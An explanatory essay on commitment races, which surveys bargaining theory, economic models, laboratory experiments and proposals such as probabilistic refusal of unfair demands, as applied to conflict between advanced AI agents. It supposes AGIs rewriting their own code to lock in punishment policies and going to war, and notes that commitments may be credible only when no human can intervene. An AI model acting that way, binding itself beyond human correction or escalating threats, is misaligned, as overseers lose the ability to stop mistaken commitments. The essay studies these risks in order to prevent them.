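# Commitment avoidance and renegotiation as an answer to commitment races

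## The commitment race and the reply that capable agents would avoid it

In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing to a course of action before it learns what the others have committed to. The idea grew out of the economics of bargaining, and since 2019 it has become a standing concern for researchers who study conflict between advanced AI systems. They worry that two agents, each unaware of the other's commitment, may commit to incompatible demands. Both can then end up worse off than under any deal they might have made.

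A common reply is that capable agents would foresee this problem and hold back from committing, attach sensible conditions to their commitments, or renegotiate once their commitments clashed. The reply is appealing because a fight that leaves everyone worse off looks like a mistake, and capable agents should make few mistakes. Whether it answers the problem depends on its assumptions about the agents and their circumstances.

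### Chicken and the power to bind oneself

A commitment is a step that binds an agent, or its successor or delegate, to a course of action it might later prefer to abandon. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains, losing options can benefit an agent when other players see the loss, because they adjust their behaviour to what they expect the agent to do. An agent dealing only with nature, by contrast, never loses by having an extra option, because it can ignore that option.

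The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. Each driver's outcomes, from best to worst, are driving on while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in plain view, the other must swerve or crash, and so swerves. The gesture works only if the other driver sees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will retaliate automatically against a nuclear attack, but keeps it secret. The machine deters nobody, and it destroys the world when a deranged American officer attacks.

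The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how commitment works in ordinary haggling. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows of the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding, so that whoever makes the first firm offer wins.

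Schelling also saw how this could go wrong. Suppose the two bargain by letter, and each is bound by an offer as soon as they sign it, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. He added that a party known by the other to be unreachable may have the advantage, because news of the other's commitment cannot deter it from making its own. These two observations already contain most of the idea of a commitment race.

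### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on an online forum for AI alignment research, Kokotajlo (2019) applied this logic to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. His argument concerns "consequentialists" in the narrow sense of agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to history. Such an agent does not care whether its options result from someone's earlier malice. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards because they will threaten others whom they expect to give in without retaliating, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is worth more than the concession.

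Moving first is an advantage among such agents because each adapts to commitments already in place. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. An agent that can do serious harm can extract concessions by a credible threat, unless its victim has already committed to refuse. Reputation normally restrains such threats. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect another demand tomorrow, and so has a reason to resist. Kokotajlo expects this restraint to fail where the stakes are very high or reputation counts for little. He adds that repetition doesn't guarantee protection, citing the folk theorem, under which many patterns of play, including lopsided ones, can be stable in repeated games. However, the theorem shows only that lopsided outcomes are possible.

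Whether an agent moves "first" in this argument depends on what it has learned about the other agent when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Tuesday, unaware of a commitment the other made on Monday, is not behind, because Monday's commitment did not influence it. An agent that correctly predicts a commitment the other will make next week, and adapts to it now, has moved second. Learning about an opponent therefore has a drawback that it does not have in other problems. The agent that studies its opponent longest may discover a demand and then submit to it, which gives it a reason to commit before it has thought much.

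Kokotajlo considers the pressure strongest in two settings. The first is deciding to become "updateless", which means following the policy that would have looked best before one learned what one now knows. He sees this as making many commitments at once. The second is acausal bargaining, in which agents that never communicate respond to their predictions of each other's reasoning. An agent whose thoughts others can inspect cannot bluff, and if it keeps thinking, it may learn something that weakens its position.

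The disaster comes when two agents commit without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

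Both solutions are respectable formal accounts of a fair division, but they can recommend different divisions. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, each values a unit equally, and B can use no more than 50. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The Nash solution picks the division with the largest product of the two gains, which gives 50 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of the most they could get. That maximum is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A receives about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their claims add up to 117 units. Each sees the other as the aggressor, although both made their commitments only to protect themselves.

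Kokotajlo anticipated the reply that agents would not be so stupid, since even humans can see the bad outcome coming. He grants that agents will want to learn more before doing anything drastic, but they will also want to influence others who may be learning about them, which pushes them to commit earlier than would otherwise be best. They may therefore be less wise when they commit than they later become. He compares their position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which grows a shared pot, or ending the game by taking the larger part. Both do well if passing goes on for a long time, but each would like to stop just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents would benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each gains by committing a little sooner.

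Another objection is that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AGI could make a drastic commitment by altering its own code, which no human can do, and could more easily prove that it had done so. Some AGIs might also be harder to retaliate against than any person, or care less about reputation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a broader survey, notes that AI agents can use binding commitments to cooperate where trust is scarce. It also warns that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent and makes a mistaken commitment harder to stop.

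Kokotajlo did not claim that disastrous commitments are the default, and he called the post's claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", though he added in 2020 that he considered the subject among the most important to think about. His argument depends on agents always submitting to a commitment they have learned about. It contains no numbers, so it does not show how large the temptation to commit is or how often a clash would follow.

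### Dividing 100 units

The following example builds on a scenario from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a plan of work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent severe conflict between AI systems. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can verify what the other has done until after a delay. Both may therefore lock in the demand before they find out that their demands are incompatible.

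Let the resource be 100 units. Each AI either makes a hard demand for 60, with conflict if the other refuses, or stays flexible, making no commitment and responding to whatever the other has done. Two flexible agents split the units equally. A flexible agent that meets a hard demand accepts the remaining 40, since it would otherwise get nothing. If both agents make hard demands, they clash and get nothing.

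| First agent's choice | Second agent stays flexible | Second agent demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flexible | 50 and 50 | 40 and 60 |
| Demands 60 | 60 and 40 | 0 and 0 |

The structure is that of Chicken. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes a hard demand. The two choices then have these expected values:

- hard demand: 60(1 − *p*)
- staying flexible: 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 50 − 10*p*

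The hard demand is better when 60 − 60*p* exceeds 50 − 10*p*, which happens when *p* is below 1/5. It yields 10 more units than the alternative if the other agent is flexible and 40 fewer if it is not, so it is better only when a flexible opponent is more than four times as likely as a hard one.

The game has a mixed equilibrium in which each agent makes the hard demand with probability 1/5. At that probability the two choices are equally good, so neither agent can do better by changing its own probability. The agents clash 4% of the time (1/5 × 1/5), and each expects 48 units, 2 fewer than if both were certain to stay flexible.

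The loss is that small because the hard demand is modest. If the hard demand is for 80 units and the flexible agent still gives way, the threshold rises to 3/5. In the mixed equilibrium, clashes then occur 36% of the time and each agent expects only 32 units. The 4% figure also holds only if each agent correctly estimates the other's behaviour. If the demand is for 60 units but each agent puts the other's chance of making it at 10%, each expects 54 units from committing and 49 from staying flexible. Both therefore commit and get nothing.

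### How sensible choices produce a bad result

In that last case, each agent made the better choice by its own estimate. Economists judge a choice *ex ante* by what the agent believes when it chooses, and *ex post* by what results. A clash is always inefficient ex post, because some division of the 100 units would have been better for both agents, which is why the reply is so plausible. But DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that this does not show that every strategy that risks a clash was a poor one ex ante. A gamble can turn out badly even if it was worth taking, and here both agents take the same gamble against each other.

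DiGiovanni names two kinds of uncertainty that can lead capable agents into conflict. The first is private information. A side may exaggerate its chances of winning a fight, and the other may be unable to check. The second is uncertainty about the other side's demand, which matters more for commitment races because an agent may choose to remain uncertain. An agent that waits to learn its counterpart's demand before choosing its own gives up the chance to influence that demand, so both sides have a reason to choose without looking. DiGiovanni thinks updatelessness does not remove this reason. It may keep an agent from committing merely because it overlooked a fair division, but two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are still playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, and they may not start with the same expectations.

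The estimate of 10% is open to objection, because each AI can see that the other is in the same position and should expect it to find committing attractive too. But correcting the estimate would not lead both agents to stay flexible. If each were sure that the other would stay flexible, a hard demand would bring 60 instead of 50, and both would again want to make one. The only estimate that both can hold and that also proves correct is 1/5, and at that estimate the agents still sometimes clash.

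The objection succeeds if the two decisions are so closely linked that each agent can treat its own choice as settling the other's. The agents then compare 50 each with nothing each, and both stay flexible. DiGiovanni doubts that such links would be common. Two agents may accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently, attend to different evidence, or have learned to bargain against different opponents. He still expects that very capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he disputes particular arguments that treat this as assured.

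He also warns against drawing confidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is an easier kind of problem. In it, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they can read each other's commitments, each can promise to cooperate on condition that the other makes the same promise, which solves the problem. Dividing the 100 units is harder, because splits of 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60 are all efficient and the agents disagree about which to choose. Greater ability helps agents reach a result they all want, but it is not guaranteed to help them choose between results they rank differently, because their opponents become more capable too.

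### Three forms of the reply

The claim that capable agents would escape the race covers three different proposals, and "capable" has a different meaning in each.

One proposal is that capable agents would hold back because they have the foresight to predict that hard demands may clash and would decide that the risk is too great. In the example, holding back is the better choice only when the other agent's chance of committing is above 1/5. An agent that holds back gets 50 if its counterpart does the same and 40 if it does not, so it avoids the clash but can be exploited. It is also hard for both agents to keep holding back, because the more confident an agent is that its counterpart will hold back, the more it expects to gain by committing.

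Conditional commitment demands a different skill, because the agent must foresee the relevant contingencies, write them into its commitment, and verify what the other side has committed to. For example, an AI might commit to demand 60 units unless it finds that the other agent has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni points out that a counterpart who can see this exception may exploit it by making a high demand and waiting for the first agent to back down. An agent that fears this has a reason to leave the exception out.

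Renegotiation relies on agents to repair a clash between their commitments if one arises. They need to recognise a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off, and be able to adopt it in place of the conflict their commitments would otherwise cause. Such improvements are easy to find in the example, because nearly any division of the 100 units leaves both agents with more than nothing. Agreeing on one is harder, since each agent will prefer a division that favours it, and the original dispute may begin again. Some researchers try to avoid this problem with safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.

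Renegotiation also raises the question of how binding the commitments were. Schelling noticed that the seller of the house could pay the third party to the buyer's bet a small sum to release the buyer. If such releases are easy to arrange, the bet gives the buyer little power over the price. Making them impossible would give him that power but leave no remedy when the seller has also made a firm commitment.

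Any version of the reply should be judged by what it assumes about the other agent, about timing, and about what can be undone. It may require the other agent to reason in the same way, hold similar expectations, or respond to what it sees. It may also require that the agents have time to think, communicate or verify before anyone commits, or that something can still be saved after a clash. Better technology or well-designed institutions could bring about some of these conditions, and a reply that rests on them offers a real, if limited, solution. But the race itself gives each agent a reason to break other conditions. For example, if the reply works only because both agents wait, its proponents still have to explain why neither would take the 60 units it could get while the other waits.

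## Models in which fully rational bargainers commit anyway

Foresight would be enough to stop a commitment race if agents who correctly predicted each other's behaviour always preferred to hold back. Economists have tested this idea in several models where the bargainers know what is at stake, know that the other side is rational, and predict its behaviour correctly. In some of these models the bargainers settle at once, while in others both try to commit and often end up with nothing. The bargainers are equally rational in all of them, so the outcomes differ because commitments work differently.

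### Commitments that may not hold

Few of the commitments that Schelling described were perfectly reliable. In one example, which Miettinen and Perea (2015) quote in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, union officials want a wage of $2 and expect the employer to offer $1.60. They persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would fail to get close to $2. The officials would then lose their positions if they accepted much less, but events may give them an excuse to back down. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, imagine a government that insists on sharing the burden of climate policy in proportion to emissions per head. If new evidence shows that its emissions are higher than expected, it can no longer maintain that demand.

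Vincent Crawford formally modeled this uncertainty in 1982. As Dutta (2012) explains in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, two players announce demands at the same time, without knowing what it would cost them to back down. If the demands are incompatible, each player learns its cost and then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. Miettinen and Vanberg report that when the chance that a commitment holds is low enough, the only equilibrium has both players making aggressive and incompatible demands, each gambling that its own commitment will hold and the other's will not.

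### Ellingsen and Miettinen's result

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, simplified the problem and reached a starker conclusion. Two players divide a pie worth 1, and each wants as large an expected share as possible. The game runs as follows:

1. At the same time, each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost *c* to attempt a commitment to some share of the pie.
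2. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. A player whose attempt fails is in the same position as one who stayed flexible.
3. If neither player is committed, they reach an ordinary bargain, which the calculations below take to be an equal split. If only one is committed, it gets its demand and the other gets the rest. If both are committed to incompatible demands, both get nothing.

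Ellingsen and Miettinen solve the game by iterated strict dominance. A choice is strictly dominated if some alternative gives a higher expected payoff whatever the other player does, so a rational player never makes it. Once both players rule out such choices, further choices may become dominated, and the process repeats. This method requires only that the players are rational and know enough about each other's rationality. They don't have to guess correctly what the other will do or settle on one of several equilibria.

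Commitments to half the pie or less are ruled out first. A flexible player already gets half when the other player is uncommitted. When the other player is committed, the flexible player gets everything the other's demand leaves, and no compatible commitment could secure more. Committing to half or less therefore has a cost and no benefit.

Every commitment that remains is for more than half the pie, so any two that succeed will clash, and a moderate demand is no safer than an extreme one. A player could attempt to commit to 0.7, or could plan to attempt the whole pie with probability 0.7 and otherwise stay flexible. If the player's attempt would succeed, then against an uncommitted opponent the moderate demand brings 0.7, while the plan brings 0.85 on average (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5). Against a committed opponent, the moderate demand brings nothing, so the plan cannot do worse. The plan also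 incurs the commitment cost less often. The same comparison rules out every other demand between a half and the whole.

That leaves two choices: attempt to take everything, or stay flexible. With *q* = 0.8, and leaving out the small cost, a player's expected share is:

| Player's choice | Other player stays flexible | Other player attempts the whole pie |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flexible | 0.50 | 0.10 |
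| Attempts the whole pie | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The figure of 0.18 is an average over four possible outcomes. Both attempts succeed 64% of the time, and both players get nothing. The player alone succeeds 16% of the time and takes the whole pie, and the opponent alone succeeds another 16% of the time and takes it instead. Both attempts fail in the remaining 4% of cases, and the players split the pie equally. A player who stays flexible against the same opponent gets half the pie only when the opponent's attempt fails, which happens 20% of the time, so its average share is 0.10.

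Attempting to claim the whole pie is therefore better in both columns. In general, it adds *q*/2 to a player's expected share against a flexible opponent and *q*(1 − *q*)/2 against one who also attempts it. If the attempt costs less than the smaller gain, which is 0.08 in the example, both players make it. They clash with probability *q*², and each expects (1 − *q*²)/2 of the pie before costs, rather than the half each would get if both stayed flexible.

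The loss depends heavily on how reliable commitments are, and making them more reliable leaves both players worse off in this model. At *q* = 0.3, the players clash only 9% of the time and each still expects about 0.46.

Each player correctly expects the other to try to take everything, knows how likely a clash is, and still does better by trying too. More reasoning about the opponent does not help, because such reasoning eliminates the moderate demands. The key finding reported in Miettinen's (2022) survey of this research, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, is that costly commitments that may fail can make inefficiency unavoidable.

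This result differs from the 100-unit example because the demand is larger. An agent that gave way there still got 40 units, whereas one that gives way to a demand for everything gets nothing, so it has no share to protect by holding back. If players were limited to demands of 0.6, a player facing a likely commitment would expect 0.42 from staying flexible and only 0.18 from attempting its own commitment, so holding back would make sense again. The result also depends on flexible players accepting nothing at all, which is a strong assumption about agents that could refuse.

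### Perfectly reliable commitments

Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes if commitment attempts never fail. In two of them, one player commits to the whole pie and the other stays flexible and gets nothing. The flexible player has no reason to commit too, because that would cause a clash and still cost *c*. These outcomes waste none of the pie, and one side does hold back, but the players' foresight doesn't determine which side.

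The remaining equilibrium is mixed, like the one in the 100-unit example. With equal bargaining positions, each player commits to the whole pie with probability 1 − 2*c*. If committing costs 1% of the pie, each player commits 98% of the time, both commit about 96% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 1% of the pie. Lowering the cost makes the outcome worse, because each player will then commit on a smaller chance that the other is flexible.

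In a related working paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) find that players cannot reach efficient compromises even when side payments between them are unlimited. The only alternative to costly conflict in their model is a very unequal relationship in which one party has authority over the other.

Even that alternative disappears if commitments are slightly unreliable. With a cost of 0.01 and equal bargaining positions, attempting to commit is dominant for any *q* between about 0.02 and 0.98. A player has a reason to resist a commitment that will probably hold, but would not have that reason if the commitment were certain to hold.

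### Commitments that lapse or can be withdrawn

The 2008 model treats a clash as final. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the players keep bargaining. Their commitments last, but each may decay at random, and a player without a commitment can make a new one. The players still begin by committing to incompatible shares. They then wait in a war of attrition, each hoping the other's commitment will decay first, and they agree once one does. The terms are more equal when commitments decay faster. More patient players, and those with stronger commitments, can expect a larger share.

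When commitments decay, a clash therefore delays agreement instead of permanently preventing it. Foresight still does not prevent the initial clash, and decay helps only if there is something left to divide when the commitments lapse. It would do little for two agents whose commitments triggered an immediate and destructive fight.

Shorter commitments can remove the delay as well. Miettinen and Perea study players who take turns making offers and whose commitments expire after every round. Before each offer, both players can commit to a minimum share, at a cost that rises with that share. The proposer has no reason to commit, since she will see the responder's commitment and can offer what it requires. The responder, knowing this, commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather concede than wait another round, so they agree immediately.

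With many possible rounds, negligible commitment costs and a 10% loss of value per round, the proposer gets about 47% and the responder about 53%. Without commitments, these shares would be reversed. The proposer does hold back from committing, but she does so because she will see the responder's commitment before making her offer, which neither agent can do in a commitment race. Miettinen and Perea add that inefficiency would return if the players expected commitments to bind in later rounds too.

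In a model that Abhinay Muthoo published in 1996, each player can back down from its demand at a cost that both players know in advance and that rises with the size of the concession. Dutta explains that this model has a single efficient outcome, in which a player's share increases with its own cost of conceding further. Commitment power therefore affects how much each player gets, but not the total.

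A variant by Dutta shows why a large demand can backfire when these costs are known. Suppose backing down costs a player 1 unit for every unit it gives up relative to its demand. If the first player is expected to demand 0.8 of the pie, the second can demand 0.41, which takes the total 0.21 over the size of the pie. By backing down, the second player would receive only 0.20 and incur a cost of 0.21, so it will stand firm. The first player would receive 0.59 at the same cost, so it prefers to back down. The first player's large demand has therefore made the second player's demand more credible. In this variant, no player can sustain a demand for more than two-thirds of the pie. Dutta explores commitment through costly concessions further in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*.

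However, being able to withdraw does not by itself prevent clashes. Crawford's players can withdraw, but they still clash because they make their demands before they know the costs of withdrawing. Muthoo's players avoid clashes because each can calculate beforehand who would yield. Agents that cannot inspect each other's commitments are closer to Crawford's case.

### More parties and other voting rules

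Miettinen and Vanberg extend the analysis to three or more players, who negotiate in rounds until they agree. Before each round, every player can attempt to commit to rejecting any proposal that gives it less than some minimum. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, and a randomly chosen player then makes a proposal. Delay reduces the players' payoffs, so immediate agreement would be best for the group.

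If agreement requires everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which the players make aggressive commitments and risk delay. With three players, this equilibrium works much like the two-player model. The players agree in a given round unless both responders are committed. If commitments hold 80% of the time and each round of delay shrinks the pie by 10%, each player expects about 0.28 of the pie instead of a third.

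An efficient equilibrium with more moderate commitments may also exist, but only if commitments are likely enough to hold. In this equilibrium, the proposer can satisfy every responder even if all their commitments hold. When one fails, the proposer keeps the surplus, so each responder is tempted to demand more in the hope of capturing it. The equilibrium breaks down when the chance that at least one of the other responders' commitments fails exceeds one half. With *n* players, efficiency therefore requires each commitment to hold with probability at least (1/2)^(1/(*n* − 2)), which is 50% for three players and about 92% for ten.

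Below this threshold, each player would gain by committing even if all of them expected the others not to. Miettinen and Vanberg therefore stress that the inefficiency is more than a failure to coordinate. Their result is a counterexample to the idea that players will refrain from committing if they trust one another to refrain.

This result depends on the unanimity requirement. If a proposal can pass with even one player opposed, the only equilibrium outcome is immediate agreement, and no player commits to demanding more than it could expect by waiting. A player who demands too much is left out of the winning coalition, so the players undercut each other's demands. Changing the voting rule would not help when there are only two bargainers, such as a lone pair of AI systems, because any agreement needs the consent of both.

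### What people do in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested whether people make the extreme demands that such theories predict. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over €12 in each of 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. The proposer offered a division, and the responder set the smallest amount they would accept. If the pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

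A third of the participants played this ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer did not see the responder's minimum before making an offer. In another version, responders could first commit, visibly and irrevocably, to reject anything below a chosen amount. In the last version, both sides could commit this way simultaneously. Self-interested responders who could commit should have demanded €10, leaving proposers with the €2 they would get anyway. Proposers had nothing to gain from committing, since they could wait and respond to the responder's demand.

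Responders who could commit demanded only €6.45 on average, and none committed to €10. When both sides could commit, proposers also committed, contrary to the prediction. By the late rounds, almost all commitments on both sides were for €5 or €6, and hardly any clashed. Compared with the ordinary game, agreement in the final round was about 21 percentage points more likely when only responders could commit, and about 26 points more likely when both sides could.

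Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities fit this pattern best. Simple dislike of unequal outcomes does not explain why responders with the power to commit asked for less than proposers did in the ordinary game. Whatever the motive, the participants avoided conflict by committing to the same fair division rather than by refusing to commit.

The experiment doesn't test the 2008 prediction directly, because its commitments always held. The participants also had an obvious equal split to aim for and many rounds in which to learn what others would do. Agents that meet once, with different ideas of fairness, would have neither advantage. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a less reassuring experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose how much backing down would cost them. Information about the proposer's commitment did not change responders'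 own commitments, so the risk of an impasse did not seem to restrain them.

Repeated dealings can give even purely self-interested players a reason to settle on equal demands. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025), two players divide a new pie in every period, and the last successful division becomes the default when both stay flexible. A player who gives in to a demand for everything therefore sets a precedent that hurts them in later periods. Pei proves that when the players are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half the pie in almost every period. If past agreements do not affect the default, the players never commit to anything less than the whole pie. Fair behaviour can therefore be stable, but other equilibria also exist, and a single decisive encounter gives the players no future precedent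 to protect.

### Agreeing not to commit

The 2008 model's largest omission is that it does not let the players make a binding agreement, before the game begins, that neither will commit. With *q* = 0.8, both would want such an agreement because it would raise each player's expected share from 0.18 to 0.50. The choice between staying flexible and trying to commit to the whole pie is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, which conditional promises can solve if each side can read the other's promise.

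A promise to stay flexible would not be enough, because if one player keeps it, the other expects 0.90 from breaking it and 0.50 from keeping it. The players would need an enforceable agreement to stay flexible that covers every effective means of commitment and takes effect before either player could use one. Two agents that can bind themselves before they make contact could not reach such an agreement in time.

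Unequal bargaining positions create another difficulty. A player that expects only a small share of the pie when both stay flexible may do better in a contest where either side might win everything than under an agreement to hold back. At *q* = 0.8 and negligible cost, it prefers the contest if its share under ordinary bargaining would be less than one-sixth. The stronger player could offer it a better deal in exchange for restraint, but they would then have to bargain over its terms, and either could gain by being the first to commit to a demand in that negotiation.

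## Refusing unfair demands with a set probability

Ellingsen and Miettinen's bargainers try to take everything because a player without a commitment accepts whatever the other leaves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, thinks no sensible agent would accept such terms. In a comment under *The Commitment Races problem*, he argued that commitment races occur only between agents that "act like idiots" when they face an apparently committed opponent. He proposes refusing an unfair demand just often enough that the opponent does not gain by making it.

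### How the rule works

Yudkowsky's example is the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes a division of $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses it. Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair, but the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. Since 5/6 × $6 = $5, the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5.

The responder gets $4 about five times in six, which is worth about $3.33 on average. Between them the players expect $8.33, so refusals waste about $1.67 of the $10. In general, the responder accepts a demand for *D* dollars, where *D* is more than 5, with a probability just under 5/*D*. Ignoring the small margin, the results are:

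| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected waste | Responder's share if it always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 | $5 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 | $4 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 | $1 |

The responder bears almost all of the waste. The proposer loses only the small amount that results from the responder rounding down its chance of accepting.

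*Ultimatum Game*, a wiki page on the proposal, explains why simpler rules fail. A responder that accepts every offer will get low ones, and one that refuses everything below $5 will get nothing from a proposer who believes that $4.99 is fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts the $4.99 offer about 99.8% of the time, so small disagreements about fairness rarely prevent a deal.

The rule would also make war less likely in Kokotajlo's example of two AIs that go to war over different definitions of bullying. One AI claims 67 of 100 units, and the other thinks 50 each is fair. If the second AI followed the rule, it would accept the claim almost 75% of the time, which would reduce the chance of war from 100% to about 25%.

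### Counteroffers that are worse for both sides

Yudkowsky proposed a related method in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 points each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth if the other cooperates in all four. This would give the first agent 14 points and the second 9.

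Accepting 9 points is better than getting 8, but an agent known to accept would receive only offers like that. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. An agent that considers 12 points each fair can therefore accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other agent. It should refuse 11 for itself and 13 for the other, even though 11 is more than 10, because the other agent would gain by demanding more than its fair 12.

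Each agent can apply this principle by preparing a series of fallback offers, starting with the division it considers fair. Each later offer is much worse for the agent making it and slightly worse for the other. The agents settle where their two series meet.

Suppose A thinks a fair split of 100 units is 50 each, while B thinks it is 40 for A and 60 for B. Each is willing to give up 5 units for every unit the other loses, leaving some units unused. With A's share listed first, A's offers go from 50–50 to 45–49 and 40–48, and B's go from 40–60 to 39–55 and 38–50. If they continue in smaller steps, they meet at 37.5 for A and 47.5 for B. B would have received 50 by accepting A's equal split. A larger claim would have reduced B's share further. If B had claimed 70, they would have met at 25 for A and 45 for B.

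This settlement wastes 15 units but avoids a complete breakdown. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient while giving the parties no incentive to misrepresent their preferences. In a reply to the 2013 post, Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other considers its fair share, here 40 for A and 50 for B. That wastes only 10 units, but an agent's claim then affects only the other's share. Another commenter objected that even a slightly spiteful agent would exaggerate its claim, since it would lose nothing. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises and generalises Yudkowsky's approach by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

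The method works only if both agents are free to make further offers. An agent locked into a demand for 60 units cannot make them, and an agent that is still free may gain by opting out of the procedure. Yudkowsky also warns that a penalty must account for the other side's outside opportunities. Probabilistic refusal has the same problem. If a proposer can repeat its $6 demand once after a refusal, its chance of success rises from 5/6 to 35/36, and its expected gain is $5.83. A refusal must therefore be final. But both players lose from a refusal, so both would want to renegotiate, and a proposer who expects this has less to fear from refusal.

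### Why refuse once the demand has been made?

A responder facing a $6 demand can accept and get $4 or refuse and get nothing. Refusing cannot change a demand that the proposer has already made, so Kokotajlo's narrow "consequentialist", who looks only at the consequences of the available actions, would accept.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the same difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined people who cannot deceive one another and who normally never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, even when doing so would harm them greatly. The best response for others would be to become "threat-ignorers", because a threat-fulfiller would expect to lose by threatening someone who never gives in.

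In Parfit's story, two people share an island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave ends this by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. Later, the threat-fulfiller forgets the change and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, but that the refusal itself was irrational.

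Yudkowsky rejects this distinction. Under "logical decision theory", the family of theories he favours, an agent treats its choice as the output of a reasoning process that others may have predicted. A responder can therefore consider how its policy affects the offers it receives, even after it has seen the offer. *Ultimatum Game* contrasts this with causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action will cause, and so would accept an offer of $1.

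Refusing with a set probability also makes Parfit's policy much less dangerous. If the threat-fulfiller values his life a million times as much as the coconut, his victim can make the threat a bad bet by refusing with a probability slightly above one in a million, and can hand over the coconut the rest of the time. Whether refusing is rational on the rare occasion when the policy calls for it remains in dispute.

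Logical decision theory does not by itself explain why $5 should be the standard. A responder using it could refuse any offer below $9, and a proposer who merely adapts to predicted behaviour would then offer $9. If both players use the theory, each could try the same tactic. *Ultimatum Game* says nobody has formally derived a solution to this case from first principles. Yudkowsky's informal answer assumes a fair division, such as the Shapley value, a formula that rewards each party for its average contribution.

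The rule also requires the responder to know where a demand came from. *Ultimatum Game* recommends giving in at most 55% of the time to a robot built to demand $9, because always giving in would encourage people to build such robots. But a farmer should not reject a poor harvest as if it were an unfair offer. A designer who wants an agent's demand to succeed therefore has a reason to make the demand look like a fact of nature.

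### Punishing the other side's idea of fairness

Martín Soto, replying to Yudkowsky in the same discussion, pointed out that the proposer can use this strategy too. Yudkowsky's responder penalises proposers who depart from its idea of fairness. A proposer with a different idea of fairness could examine the responder's policy and penalise it for insisting on $5. If the responder changes its policy to avoid the penalty, it will be following the proposer's standard. Each player must choose whether to shape the other's incentives or respond to them, and Soto sees no general reason why both would make compatible choices.

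His objection becomes more serious when worked out in numbers. Suppose a proposer demands $6 from responders who always accept, but $9 from any responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule. If the rule-follower accepts the $9 demand 55% of the time, it expects $0.55, while giving up the rule would bring $4. The punishment costs the proposer very little, because the rule makes all unfair demands almost equally profitable. The proposer expects $4.95 from the $9 demand, only five cents less than from a fair offer.

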